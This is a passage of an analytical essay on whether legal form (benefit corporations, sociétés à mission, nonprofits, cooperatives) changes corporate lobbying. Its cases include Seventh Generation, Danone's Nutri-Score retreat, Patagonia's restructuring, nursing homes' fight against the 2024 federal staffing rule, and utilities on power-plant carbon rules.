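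Their findings suggest that investors affect whether companies choose the form. After raising a fund with social aims, venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in a PBC in a given year. More than 20 states have also passed laws that stop public pension funds, which supply a large share of venture capital, from considering anything except financial returns. After a state passed such a law, startups based there became 0.9 percentage points less likely to incorporate as PBCs, a steep fall given that the average rate in the sample was 1.4%.

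Founders presumably did not become more public-spirited when the pension rules changed, so some evidently choose the form because certain investors like it. The timing of conversions also fits this explanation. Of the 372 companies that converted to PBC status and also raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when the investors usually had the power to block the change. PBC status is therefore weaker evidence that a company's leaders care about the public than it would be if only idealists chose it.

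The pension laws may also be the closest thing available to an outside event that changes companies' legal form. A researcher could compare the later lobbying of startups formed just before and just after a state passed such a law, but the comparison would be hard to trust. The laws came out of a wider political campaign against socially minded business, and that campaign could affect lobbying directly. Few of the startups are also old enough to have lobbied.

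Chen and Mezzanotti find that PBCs are more likely than other startups to file patents on environmental technology, though no more likely to file patents overall. This is one sign that PBCs behave differently, but it could easily be a selection effect, since a founder with an idea for cleaner batteries has an obvious reason to choose the form. The paper leaves open whether PBCs keep their social promises.

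### What the charters commit companies to

A charter can restrain lobbying only if its stated purpose is specific enough to conflict with a position on a bill. For *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) read the charters of 13 Delaware public benefit corporations, made up of the three then listed on a stock exchange and ten of the largest with venture funding. Most of the stated purposes were vague. Lemonade, an insurer, commits to using technology and social impact to become "the world's most loved insurance company". Vital Farms, which sells eggs and butter, lists bringing joy to customers among its aims.

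It is hard to think of a lobbying position that would breach either of these. Lemonade could support or oppose a rule on how insurers handle claims and say either way that customers would love it for doing so. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon found only one purpose that an outsider could measure, MPower's purpose of lending to students from low-income backgrounds. MPower was the company in Delaware's first ruling on PBC directors' duties. Even MPower could oppose a consumer-protection rule by arguing that compliance costs would force it to lend to fewer of these students.

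Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's main argument is that a PBC's commitment is only as strong as its stockholders' willingness to put social value ahead of profit. Only stockholders can elect the directors, approve mergers and amend the charter, as at a conventional corporation. A listed PBC's share price also depends on its earnings, so its managers face the usual pressure from the market. They give the example of Etsy, the online craft marketplace, which had B Lab's certification when it was listed and planned to become a PBC. After Etsy missed its earnings targets and activist investors bought in, it gave up both the certification and the plan.

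Reporting requirements add little discipline. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite an early study in which 8–10% of benefit corporations had produced the reports required by state law, and another in which one of 697 Nevada benefit corporations had posted its report online. Later studies found higher rates, but most were still well below 20%. According to BBB National Programs' *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*, a researcher named Lucas found that benefit corporations certified by B Lab wrote the most extensive reports. Among the rest, those that mentioned B Lab wrote more than those that did not. This suggests that private certification leads to more disclosure than the statutes do, although companies already inclined to disclose may be more likely to seek certification.

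Companies can write stronger commitments into their own charters. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, checked whether listed PBCs do. The study covered all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies still looking for a business to buy. Dammann matched each of the 17 with financial data to 20 conventional Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years, which gave 340 charters for comparison.

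| Commitment | Listed PBCs that have it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| More than a simple majority needed to drop PBC status | 4 |
| Share classes with unequal votes | 9 |
| Either of the above | 11 |
| Charter terms that make stockholder suits easier | 0 |
| B Lab certification, directly or through subsidiaries | 12 |
| Special majority, unequal votes or certification | 16 |

Of the 15 companies that let a simple majority end their PBC status, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers had not simply overlooked special majorities. The PBCs' charters limited stockholder lawsuits as much as the matched companies' charters did, and the two groups had similar boards and similar ratings for environmental and social performance.

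Dammann argues that fears of mere greenwashing are overdone, since 16 of the 19 companies use at least one device, and that lawmakers should give the form time to develop. PBCs whose law firms had handled such listings before were more likely to have the stronger terms, so practice may improve as lawyers gain experience. But some of the devices counted are weak commitments. B Lab's certification covers a company's past record and can lapse. Unequal voting shares protect whatever the founders want, which may be the public benefit now and something else in ten years. Only the special majority protects the public purpose itself, and four companies have it.

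None of these studies rules out that being a benefit corporation makes it easier for leaders to lobby in the public interest if they already want to. Examples from individual companies are better evidence on that question.

### Seventh Generation and ingredient labels

Seventh Generation makes household cleaners that it markets as safer for people and the environment. B Lab has certified the company since 2007, three years before any US state offered the benefit corporation form. The company has campaigned for stricter chemical-safety laws, most clearly documented in its work on a California bill about labels.

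Food makers in the United States must list their ingredients, but no federal law required the same of makers of cleaning products. In early 2016 Seventh Generation was pushing AB 708, a California bill to make those manufacturers disclose their ingredients. Fortune (2016) reported that the company had voluntarily labelled its own products for at least a dozen years. The bill did not become law. The next year a state senator, Ricardo Lara, introduced a similar bill, SB 258. Branna (2017) reported in April that a group of companies had endorsed it, including Seventh Generation, The Honest Company, Dr. Bronner's, Beautycounter, Earth Friendly Products and Makes 3.

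Seventh Generation probably gave up very little by taking this position, because it already printed the information that the bill would make everyone print. Its chief executive, John Replogle, said in a statement carried by the trade magazine Happi that nearly ten years of ingredient labelling had built customers' trust and "grown the bottom line". Replogle dates the start of labelling later than Fortune does, and BCPP's *A Guide to Cleaning Product Ingredients*, from a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, credits green brands with decades of full disclosure. In all three accounts, the labelling began before the legal form existed.

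The costs would fall on competitors that had kept their formulas private. They would need new labels and might have to reveal fragrance ingredients they regarded as trade secrets. Heinz and Halbur (2017), in *Cleaning Product Right to Know Act Appears to be Moving Forward*, reported that summer that opponents considered disclosing every ingredient needlessly tedious, even with narrow exceptions. Opponents also argued that a niche market gave a distorted picture of what the bill would impose on manufacturers in general. The second argument was self-interested but economically fair, because a small company whose customers pay extra for transparency has much less to lose from compulsory labels than a bleach maker that competes on price.

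A committee of the California Assembly amended the bill in June to reduce the burden on employers. By the time the bill passed in September, much larger companies had come to support it. NRDC's *In California, Cleaning Product Companies to Come Clean on Ingredients* lists Procter & Gamble, SC Johnson, Ecolab, Reckitt Benckiser (RB) and WD40 among the supporters, along with the industry's trade association. These were conventional for-profit companies. A researcher who recorded only the final positions would have seen no difference between Seventh Generation and Procter & Gamble.

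Their positions differed more at the start. Seventh Generation had wanted manufacturers to disclose every intentionally added ingredient, including the components of fragrances, both on the package and online. The law was milder, and Arnold & Porter's *California Legislature Passes First in Nation Cleaning Products Disclosure Law* (2017) explains that it gave manufacturers a choice between two ways of disclosing certain ingredients on the label. According to CalMatters' *SB 258*, they could also protect the identity of some chemicals by giving only a generic name. The chemicals they must disclose include those on any of 22 official lists and fragrance allergens that the European Union has identified.

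Seventh Generation backed disclosure early, while the outcome was undecided, and asked for more than its large competitors would later accept. Both facts are equally consistent with a belief in consumers' right to know and with a strategy of raising rivals' costs. The company's response to a proposed restriction on an ingredient its own products depended on would better distinguish the two motives.

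The company backed AB 708 before Unilever, a conventional multinational, bought it in late 2016, and it backed SB 258 afterward. Its position does not seem to have softened under the new owner. That counts against the idea that a parent's legal form decides how its subsidiary lobbies, at least where the lobbying is good for the brand. Unilever had bought a business whose reputation rested partly on disclosure, so it would have had little reason to stop the company from asking for more disclosure.

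### Danone and Nutri-Score

Danone, the French food group, had a similar incentive to support a label, but the label's rules later changed. It sells yoghurt, plant-based drinks, bottled water and infant formula. In June 2020 its shareholders voted to make it a *société à mission*, a status that French law had created the year before. A company with this status writes a purpose and social and environmental objectives into its articles. A special committee monitors its progress, and an independent body must verify that progress. Delaware's statute requires no outside check, so on paper the French form is stricter.

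Shareholders still hold the power, however. Danone kept the new status, but its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed it, in March 2021 after activist funds complained about the company's weak returns.

Nutri-Score is a label on the front of food packages that runs from a green A to a red E. A product gets points for calories, sugar, saturated fat and salt, and loses points for fibre, protein, and fruit and vegetables. Fewer points mean a better grade. France adopted the scheme in 2017 as a voluntary label, because EU law does not let one country make such a label compulsory. Danone was one of the first big manufacturers to use it, while Nestlé, Coca-Cola and several other multinationals were promoting a rival design. Danone later joined a call for the EU to make Nutri-Score compulsory everywhere.

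This support began three years before Danone changed its legal form, so the form cannot have caused it. The support was also probably good for business, because a compulsory label would have put green letters on much of what Danone sold and red ones on many other companies' products. Water gets an A and plain yoghurt scores well, while biscuits, chocolate and sugary drinks mostly score badly.

Then the scientists who maintain Nutri-Score tightened it. Under the revised method, which some countries began to apply in 2024, drinkable yoghurts and plant-based drinks count as beverages, which have stricter thresholds. Some drinkable yoghurts dropped from an A or a B to a D or an E. In September 2024 Danone announced that it would take the label off its drinkable dairy and plant-based products. It argued that the new method gave a mistaken picture of their nutritional quality by treating them like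 soft drinks.

Danone may be right about that. A drinkable yoghurt contains protein and calcium that a cola lacks, and a company can believe in a label and still dispute one of its categories. But Danone began to see less benefit in the label for exactly the products on which it had begun to hurt the company. A grading scheme helps shoppers much less if manufacturers can remove the bad grades. Danone was a *société à mission* throughout, with a committee and an outside verifier, and that status did not prevent the withdrawal.

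Dropping a voluntary label strongly hints at how Danone will lobby, though it is not itself lobbying. A better test is whether Danone would still want the EU to make the label compulsory with the tougher scoring, since it would then have to print a D or an E on its own bottles. A speaker quoted by B Lab U.S. & Canada called Danone's advocacy policy a good model for other corporations, but even under a good policy, Danone itself would decide whether the revised label serves the public.

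### Patagonia's shares and its political spending

Patagonia, the California outdoor-clothing company, became a benefit corporation in January 2012, as soon as California's law took effect. Dorff and colleagues mention it as one of the few established companies to have converted. The family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, owned it, so it had no outside shareholders to satisfy. Its activism began long before the conversion, and it has given 1% of its sales to environmental groups since the 1980s. In 2017 it sued the federal government over cuts to the Bears Ears national monument in Utah, and in 2018 it endorsed two candidates for the US Senate.

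In September 2022 the Chouinards gave Patagonia away. The voting shares went to the purpose trust that now controls the company, and the remaining 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a new organisation that works on environmental problems. Each year Patagonia pays out the profit it does not reinvest, which it expected to be around $100 million.

The Holdfast Collective is a social-welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Unlike a charity, it can lobby for its cause without limit, and it can back candidates as long as electoral politics is not its main activity. Its donors don't get the income-tax deduction they would get for giving to a charity. Patagonia said the status would let the collective advocate for causes and political candidates as well as make grants.

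This makes Patagonia the clearest case of owners choosing a legal form so that they could spend money on politics. The Chouinards could have given shares worth about $3 billion to a charity, but they chose a type of nonprofit with less favorable tax treatment and more political freedom, and the company cited that freedom as a reason. Seventh Generation and Danone had both the legal form and the lobbying, but nobody has shown that one led to the other.

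The political motive is well supported, but it may not have been the only reason for choosing a 501(c)(4). The tax on private foundations that own large stakes in businesses would have made an ordinary family foundation an awkward owner. The lost deduction was also smaller than it sounds, because the law caps such deductions at a share of the donor's income. Critics pointed out that the family avoided the capital-gains tax it would have owed on a sale, but a gift to a charity would have avoided that tax too, so it does not explain the choice.

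Patagonia could already lobby, sue and fund super PACs before its 2022 restructuring. The restructuring gave an advocacy group a permanent claim on the company's profits. By early 2024, that group had paid for conservation projects and given money to Democratic political organizations.

The Chouinards gave up a fortune to fund this spending, but the positions it supports seem to cost Patagonia itself little. The company passes on money it has already earned, and most of the policies the collective supports do not make a jacket more expensive to produce. Protecting wild land burdens mining and oil companies, but it does not put rival clothing companies at much of a disadvantage, and it may even help a business that sells clothes to hikers. Patagonia's concern looks sincere, but on issues where the company has little at stake. A ban on the long-lasting chemicals that outdoor brands have used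 to make fabric repel water would be a harder test, because it would apply to Patagonia's own products.

The selection effect is also about as strong here as it could be, because the founder's politics came before the legal form. The restructuring therefore cannot explain why Patagonia was political in 2017. It might explain what Patagonia does in 2047, because the trust holds all the votes, and a future chief executive who dislikes politics cannot sell the company to a conventional buyer and end the payments without the trust's agreement. But the share structure does not determine which bills the collective will support, which will depend on whoever is running it.

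## Nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes on the federal staffing rule

About 1.2 million Americans live in nursing homes. *A Closer Look at the Final Nursing Facility Rule* (2024), by the health-policy research group KFF, counts roughly 10,500 for-profit homes (73%), 3,000 nonprofit homes (21%) and 900 government-owned homes (6%). A nonprofit home has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus, so the law restricts it more tightly than it restricts any benefit corporation. In 2024 the federal government ordered all of these homes to meet the same minimum staffing levels, which makes this the clearest available case of different legal forms facing one safety rule. The rule would have cost most of the organisations that lobbied on it a lot of money, unlike the wild-land protections Patagonia campaigned for.

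### What the rule required

Federal rules already required every nursing home, whatever its size, to have a registered nurse for eight hours a day and a licensed nurse of any kind for the other sixteen. They set no minimum for aides, who do most of the washing, dressing and feeding. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, issued a new rule, *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. It required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, with at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. Any nursing staff could supply the other 0.48 hours, including licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses.

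A home with 100 residents would therefore need 348 hours of care a day, including 55 from registered nurses and 245 from aides. Every home would also need a registered nurse on site at all times. A home with 40 residents could meet the hourly minimums and still fail this requirement, because 0.55 hours per resident comes to only 22 hours of registered nurse time a day.

CMS planned to phase in the staffing levels between 2026 and 2029, with later dates for rural homes. Homes in areas short of nurses could apply for an exemption if they were making a real effort to hire. KFF reports a government estimate that about a quarter of homes might get one.

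CMS put the rule's average cost at $4.3 billion a year over ten years. Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania institute, reports that its researchers estimated in a memo for Senator Elizabeth Warren that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. That is about $330,000 per life saved. US agencies routinely accept costs of several million dollars to prevent a death, though nursing home residents usually have fewer years left than the people other rules protect. Unless the estimate of lives saved is far too high, the public benefit was large.

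### How the two associations fought it

Two trade associations speak for much of the industry. The American Health Care Association (AHCA), whose members are mostly for-profit, represents more than 14,000 nursing homes and other care facilities. LeadingAge represents about 5,400 nonprofit providers.

In *Nursing Homes React to Staffing Mandate Final Rule*, AHCA's president, Mark Parkinson, called the rule an unfunded mandate that would close homes and displace hundreds of thousands of residents. AHCA sued in a federal court in Texas on 23 May 2024, arguing that CMS had exceeded its legal authority. LeadingAge joined as a co-plaintiff in June. In October, LeadingAge's state affiliates and 20 states filed a second suit, in Iowa. The nonprofits could have left the litigation to AHCA, so their opposition went beyond showing solidarity.

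The two associations gave similar reasons. When it joined the suit, LeadingAge (2024) said that its members shared the goal of good care but could not sustain a mandate without "adequate funding and available staff". It had held this position since the Biden administration first raised the idea in 2022. It also expected the rule to hurt members that provide home health and hospice care. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that Parkinson warned the rule would most hurt homes with many residents on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, which pays homes less than Medicare does.

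The nonprofit side's cost estimate was about as high as the for-profit side's. LeadingAge estimated that the proposed rule would cost $7.1 billion a year, and an accounting firm's analysis that AHCA publicised put the cost at $6.8 billion. CMS replied that both came to about $6.3 billion in 2021 dollars, which it used for its own estimate. It attributed much of the remaining gap between LeadingAge's estimate and its own to LeadingAge's use of daily rather than quarterly staffing data. Under LeadingAge's method, a home that falls short on a few days has to hire, whereas CMS assumed that it would rearrange shifts. LeadingAge's method probably overstates the cost for homes with some slack, but CMS's assumption might be optimistic for homes that already struggle to fill weekend shifts.

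Senator Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky answered both associations in a letter of 30 June 2024 and blamed their opposition on greed (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). Their main evidence was that three companies had paid nearly $650 million to shareholders and executives while saying they couldn't afford more nurses. That is a fair challenge to those companies, but it can't explain LeadingAge's position, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to pay.

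The letter also shows that the for-profit side spent far more money. AHCA had spent nearly $17 million on lobbying since 2020, including a record $4.15 million in 2023, while LeadingAge had spent a little over $750,000. Per member, that is around $1,200 against $140, though these totals cover every issue the associations lobbied on. AHCA had also made more than $1 million in campaign contributions in each election cycle since 2020, while LeadingAge had contributed about $9,000 over four years. Comparing only their spending would miss that the two groups wanted the same thing.

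### The courts, Congress and the repeal

According to KFF's *Texas Judge Overturns Controversial Nursing Facility Staffing Rule* (2025), the associations won the Texas case on 7 April 2025, when the judge struck down the hourly minimums and the round-the-clock nurse requirement. The judge ruled that CMS could not set minimum staffing without considering the needs of each home's residents. A judge in the Iowa case also struck down the minimums in June. On 4 July, Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until the end of September 2034, in a large tax and spending law.

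Some in the industry wanted more than a delay. In August, nursing home executives gave about $4.8 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Trump Administration is Jeopardizing The Lives of Thousands of Elderly Americans*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Leading donors and industry lobbyists then lobbied the president over lunch at his golf course. In December, CMS issued *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), which took effect on 2 February 2026. CMS cited the moratorium, the court rulings, a shortage of nurses and the risk that rural and tribal homes would close.

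The donations came after the court rulings and the moratorium, so they can't have caused either, but they may have helped turn a delay into a repeal. Nonprofit homes that are charities could not legally have donated to a super PAC. Their legal form limited how they could fight the rule but did not make them support it.

### Which homes faced the larger cost

For-profit homes had much more to lose from the rule than nonprofit homes, so shared costs do not easily explain why both took the same position. The table combines KFF's figures, which use staffing data from late 2023, with staffing levels from 2018 and 2019 that Miller, Simpson and colleagues (2026) calculated for 9,510 homes in *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*. The number of homes falling short is calculated from KFF's percentages.

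| | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met all three hourly minimums | 11% | 41% | 39% |
| Met the 3.48-hour total | 52% | 79% | 71% |
| Homes short of at least one minimum | about 9,300 | about 1,800 | about 550 |
| Registered nurse hours per resident per day | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Aide hours | 2.20 | 2.49 | 2.26 |
| Total nursing hours | 3.62 | 4.03 | 3.69 |

For-profit homes made up about 80% of those that fell short. By April 2025, KFF's updated figures showed 47% of nonprofit homes meeting all three minimums, compared with 12% of for-profit ones. These figures exclude the requirement for a nurse on site at all times, which CMS estimated 22% of all homes did not meet.

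By a rough calculation, a nonprofit home with 100 residents and average staffing for a nonprofit would have met every hourly minimum without hiring anyone. A for-profit home of the same size, with average staffing for a for-profit, would have needed another 25 hours of aides' time and one hour of a registered nurse's time each day. At the wages in CMS's worked examples, $21 an hour for aides and $44 for registered nurses, the extra time would have cost about $208,000 a year. Homes vary widely around these averages, and most nonprofit homes fell short of at least one requirement.

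Many nonprofit homes already paid for the extra staff, but the rule would have forced most of their competitors to start paying too. It therefore gave these nonprofits a chance to raise their rivals' costs.

The rule would also raise wages at homes that already complied, because CMS expected homes to need about 16,000 more registered nurses, and competition for them would raise pay everywhere. If wages rose by 5%, the nonprofit home in the example would pay roughly $154,000 a year more for its existing registered nurses and aides. The for-profit home would face a similar increase on top of its hiring costs. The rule may well have been costly to both, but the for-profit home would still have lost more than twice as much.

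### Whether ownership changes how homes operate

The evidence on care doesn't support the idea that nonprofit homes lobbied like for-profit ones because they are nonprofit in name only. In Miller and colleagues' data, nonprofit homes had more nursing staff than for-profit homes in every band of Medicaid payment. Among homes that received $175 a day or less for each Medicaid resident, nonprofits averaged 3.79 hours of care and for-profits 3.35.

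Nonprofits also seemed to add more care than for-profits when payment rates were higher. After controlling for the homes' and residents' characteristics, the researchers found that nonprofits with a payment rate of $276–$300 provided 0.64 more hours of care than nonprofits with the lowest rate. The difference among for-profits was 0.34 hours. Only about a tenth of homes received more than $250, so this comparison is based on a small group. The study also compares different homes at one point in time, so it can't prove that higher payments caused the extra staffing.

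Inspectors find fewer problems at nonprofit homes too. *Care Deficiencies and Super-Organization of American Nursing Homes in Hospital Referral Region* found about 12% fewer care deficiencies at nonprofits than at for-profits across 9,001 homes, after adjusting for staffing and other factors. The usual explanation, set out in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, is that money paid to owners can't be spent on staff, and that homes with fewer staff give worse care.

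Most of this research has the same weakness as Miller and colleagues' study. A nonprofit home might do better because it serves a richer town or attracts donors, and statistical controls may not remove such differences. Studies of homes that change owners are more convincing. David Grabowski and David Stevenson followed American nursing homes that converted between 1993 and 2004. Care generally got worse at homes that became for-profit and improved at those that became nonprofit. But buyers may choose homes that are already in trouble, so the conversion need not have caused the whole change. Conversions are also uncommon. *Skilled Nursing Facility Changes in Ownership and Short-Stay Medicare Patient Outcomes* covers 1,459 homes that changed owners between 2016 and 2019, and only 93 of them went from nonprofit to for-profit.

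Ownership can matter even when the legal form stays the same. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 homes that private equity firms had bought with 9,562 other for-profit homes. Emergency visits and avoidable hospital stays rose at the acquired homes relative to the others. Every home was for-profit, so something other than legal form must explain the difference, such as how quickly the new owners wanted a return.

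Hospitals show a similar pattern. Jill Horwitz, a legal scholar, compared the services that American hospitals offered between 1988 and 2000. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer relatively profitable services, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, and nonprofits often fell in between. For-profits were also quicker to add or drop a service when its profitability changed. Together, these findings make it fairly likely that legal form affects what healthcare providers do, which makes the identical lobbying positions more puzzling.

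### What hospitals gain from lobbying

A 2021 study of hospitals suggests that nonprofits and for-profits may lobby for different ends. Lobbying tended to be followed by higher employee salaries at nonprofit hospitals and by a higher return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the hospital owns) at for-profit ones. At both, it tended to be followed by lower costs for uncompensated care, meaning treatment for which nobody pays. The study found no significant effect on any of these measures at government hospitals. The researchers concluded that nonprofits lobby to protect employees and for-profits lobby to benefit investors.

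This finding is weaker than it first appears because hospitals choose whether to lobby, and a growing hospital might hire lobbyists and raise pay in the same year without one causing the other. The study also measures what happened to hospitals, not which rules they supported. Uncompensated care costs could have fallen because lobbying helped more patients get insurance or because hospitals treated fewer patients who couldn't pay, which have opposite implications for the public.

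Even if the interpretation is right, a nonprofit that lobbies for its employees is not necessarily lobbying for its patients. The staffing rule would have helped both groups, because more nurses would have meant better care and lighter workloads, and labour unions backed it. But it would also have forced nursing homes to hire, and LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit homes, opposed it. So even if nonprofit hospitals' lobbying benefits their staff, nonprofit nursing homes did not lobby for their staff on this rule.

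### Why the nonprofits opposed the rule

LeadingAge's position may hide disagreement among its members. It represents nonprofit homes that met the rule, nonprofit homes that fell short, and home health and hospice providers that would have had to compete with nursing homes for nurses. A member that already complied had little reason to publicly oppose its own association. Parkinson said in June 2024 that the profession was "completely united" against the rule, but he was leading the lawsuit at the time. In their letter, Warren and Schakowsky asked both associations whether their boards had voted to sue and whether the vote was unanimous.

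No nonprofit nursing home operator appears to have publicly backed the rule. Its known supporters were unions and groups that represent older people. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, championed the minimums, and the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2024) and others filed a brief defending them in the lawsuit by Kansas and the other states. KFF Health News reported that some residents' groups first attacked the rule as too weak, then defended it once they might lose it altogether. All of these groups would have gained from better care without paying for the nurses.

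The public comments on the proposed rule would allow a better test. CMS received about 46,520, and a researcher could match those from nursing homes to each home's ownership and staffing. If nonprofit homes that already met the minimums opposed the rule as often as those that didn't, the cost of hiring couldn't explain their opposition. If those that already met the minimums tended to support the rule, LeadingAge's position didn't reflect a real difference between its members.

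Nonprofits may also have sincerely expected homes to close. Some of the strongest warnings came from tribal organisations, whose homes aren't run for shareholders' profit. In its repeal, CMS cites the National Indian Health Board's view that the rule would be catastrophic for keeping facilities open because recruiting nurses in Indian Country is so hard. An advisory group of tribal representatives supported the ten-year moratorium. Their opposition is good evidence that a provider could fear the rule without wanting to protect profits.

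Later research suggests that the fear was exaggerated, at least for most homes. In a March 2026 study summarised by Penn LDI, Rachel Werner and colleagues examined nearly 6,900 homes over 14 years in 22 states, 11 of which had no staffing mandate. They found that state mandates raised staffing and did not lead to closures. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000.

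The study does not establish what the federal rule would have done. Under the state mandates, homes mostly added aides and licensed practical nurses, while the federal rule also required more registered nurses, who are scarcer and more expensive. Werner could not fully explain the extra revenue. States may have raised their Medicaid rates, in which case the mandates worked because they were funded, as LeadingAge said they had to be. The federal rule included no increase in payment rates. The associations did not have this study in 2024, so it can't show that they knew their predictions were wrong.

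LeadingAge's argument about funding has some support. Miller and colleagues cite two government analyses in which Medicaid covered only 83% and 86% of the cost of caring for its nursing home residents in 2019. They also found that homes that are paid more employ more staff, especially if they are nonprofit, which fits the view that a lack of money keeps nonprofits from hiring more staff. Some of the researchers work at a university centre that carries LeadingAge's name, which is a reason for some caution. More public money would also benefit every home, and AHCA demanded it too.

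Both nonprofit and for-profit homes had a more specific reason to dislike the rule, which set minimums for registered nurses and aides as well as for total care. According to KFF, 79% of nonprofit homes provided at least 3.48 hours of care in total, but only 41% met all three minimums. Nearly half of the nonprofit homes that provided enough care overall would therefore have failed because they had too few registered nurses or aides. A manager who had built a good team around experienced practical nurses could reasonably resent having to change it. The same objection applied to an even larger share of for-profit homes, so it doesn't distinguish the two groups.

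The nonprofit homes' association sued over the staffing rule, even though these homes faced lower costs on average, already ran closer to the standard and had no owners to enrich, all of which should have made them more likely to support it. None of the explanations above reconciles the lawsuit with the simple prediction that a nonprofit will support a safety rule when a for-profit won't. The most plausible reading is that nonprofit status makes a home more willing to spend its own money on care, but much less willing to let the government decide how much it must spend.

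New proposals could test whether funding was the real objection. In October 2026, CMS and the states launched a $275 million programme to recruit nurses for nursing homes, which includes up to $40,000 in student loan repayment for each nurse (CMS 2026). LeadingAge had asked for this sort of help, but the programme sets no minimum staffing level. Democratic senators have instead proposed restoring the minimums through the Nurses Belong in Nursing Homes Act, which Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff's *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026) promotes. Penn LDI reports that the industry strongly opposes the bill. If Congress added enough Medicaid money to cover the extra nurses, LeadingAge would lose its main stated reason to oppose a mandate, and any remaining opposition would be much harder to reconcile with its members' mission.

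## Electric cooperatives and investor-owned utilities on power-plant pollution

Like nonprofit nursing homes, electric cooperatives have no shareholders to pay. They also belong to their customers, which gives them an extra reason to support rules that protect those customers. Some cooperatives run coal and gas plants under the same federal pollution rules as shareholder-owned companies, so their lobbying can be compared.

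### Who owns the electricity supply

Investor-owned utilities, which are for-profit companies, served 68% of US electricity customers in 2024, according to Smith (2026) in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*. Cities, states and the federal government own the public utilities. Nearly 900 cooperatives supply about 42 million people, mostly in rural areas that private companies in the 1930s thought unprofitable to connect. Cooperatives deliver about 13% of the country's electricity but generate only 5%, so they buy much of what they sell.

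Most electric cooperatives are distribution cooperatives, which run only local lines. Groups of them own generation and transmission cooperatives, which run power plants and sell electricity wholesale. Households elect the board of their distribution cooperative, and the boards of the distribution cooperatives choose the board of the generation and transmission cooperative they own.

State regulators generally let an investor-owned utility charge customers for approved equipment and add a return for shareholders, so a rule that requires expensive equipment can raise its profit. A cooperative's members want clean air and low bills, but they pay for the equipment themselves and have no outside customers to earn a return from. A cooperative that wants to keep bills low may therefore have more reason to oppose a costly rule than an investor-owned utility with an identical plant.

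### Which utilities lobbied on climate bills

Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2015), in *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, studied which utilities lobbied on the main climate bills of the 111th Congress, which sat in 2009 and 2010. They matched federal lobbying reports to data on the fuels that 1,655 utilities used. For each bill, they estimated a model of this form:

chance of lobbying = Φ(a + b₁ × coal + b₂ × renewables + b₃ × gas + b₄ × other sources + b₅ × independent)

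The function Φ turns any number into a probability. The fuel terms are logarithms of the electricity a utility generated from each source. "Independent" equals 1 for an independent generator and 0 for a traditional utility. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A coefficient is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Bill | Utilities that lobbied | Coal | Renewables | Gas | Independent |
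|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Clean Energy and Security Act | 4.9% | −0.005 (0.012) | 0.071 (0.011) | 0.066 (0.011) | 0.107 (0.131) |
| Clean Energy Jobs and American Power Act | 3.0% | −0.011 (0.014) | 0.062 (0.014) | 0.077 (0.014) | 0.284 (0.168) |
| American Clean Energy Leadership Act | 3.1% | −0.015 (0.014) | 0.064 (0.013) | 0.061 (0.013) | 0.199 (0.156) |
| CLEAR Act | 1.9% | 0.002 (0.017) | 0.083 (0.018) | 0.088 (0.018) | 0.642 (0.236) |

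If a utility with no renewable generation had a 5% chance of lobbying on the first bill, adding a million megawatt-hours of renewable generation would raise its predicted chance to about 25%, all else equal. Adding the same amount of coal power would make almost no difference. In a simpler model that left out "other sources", coal predicted lobbying on the first bill (0.023), but the effect disappeared when the team added that term.

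The study can't show whether ownership matters once coal is accounted for, because it has no measure of ownership. In their published list of utilities, Kim and colleagues class Basin Electric, a cooperative, the City of Ames, a public utility, and Alabama Power, an investor-owned one, all as traditional. They class Exelon and Duke Energy, both investor-owned, as independent. Independent generators were significantly more likely to lobby only on the CLEAR Act, but that result doesn't show whether cooperatives lobby differently. A researcher could use the names in the list to sort the utilities by ownership and rerun the model.

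The results also show whether a utility lobbied, but not which side it took. Kim and colleagues found that companies expected to gain from climate policy lobbied individually for provisions that would benefit them, while coal users worked mainly through trade associations to stop the legislation. The positions of coal-burning utilities are therefore easier to find in their associations' actions.

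### The two associations on the 2024 carbon rule

In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Coal plants that would keep running after 2038 had to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032. Those that would close before 2039 could burn 40% natural gas instead, starting in 2030, and those that would close before 2032 were exempt. New gas plants that sold more than 40% of their potential output had to meet an efficiency standard immediately and capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032.

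The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) sued on the day the EPA published its final rule. In its *Motion for Stay of EPA’s Final Rule* (2024), NRECA argued that no power plant had ever achieved 90% carbon capture, and that only three of its members' 75 or more coal units could plausibly attempt capture at any notable level. Basin Electric expected costs above $14 billion. NRECA also argued that the rule unlawfully forced a shift away from coal and gas, a decision it said belonged to Congress. Both the appeals court and the Supreme Court refused to suspend the rule.

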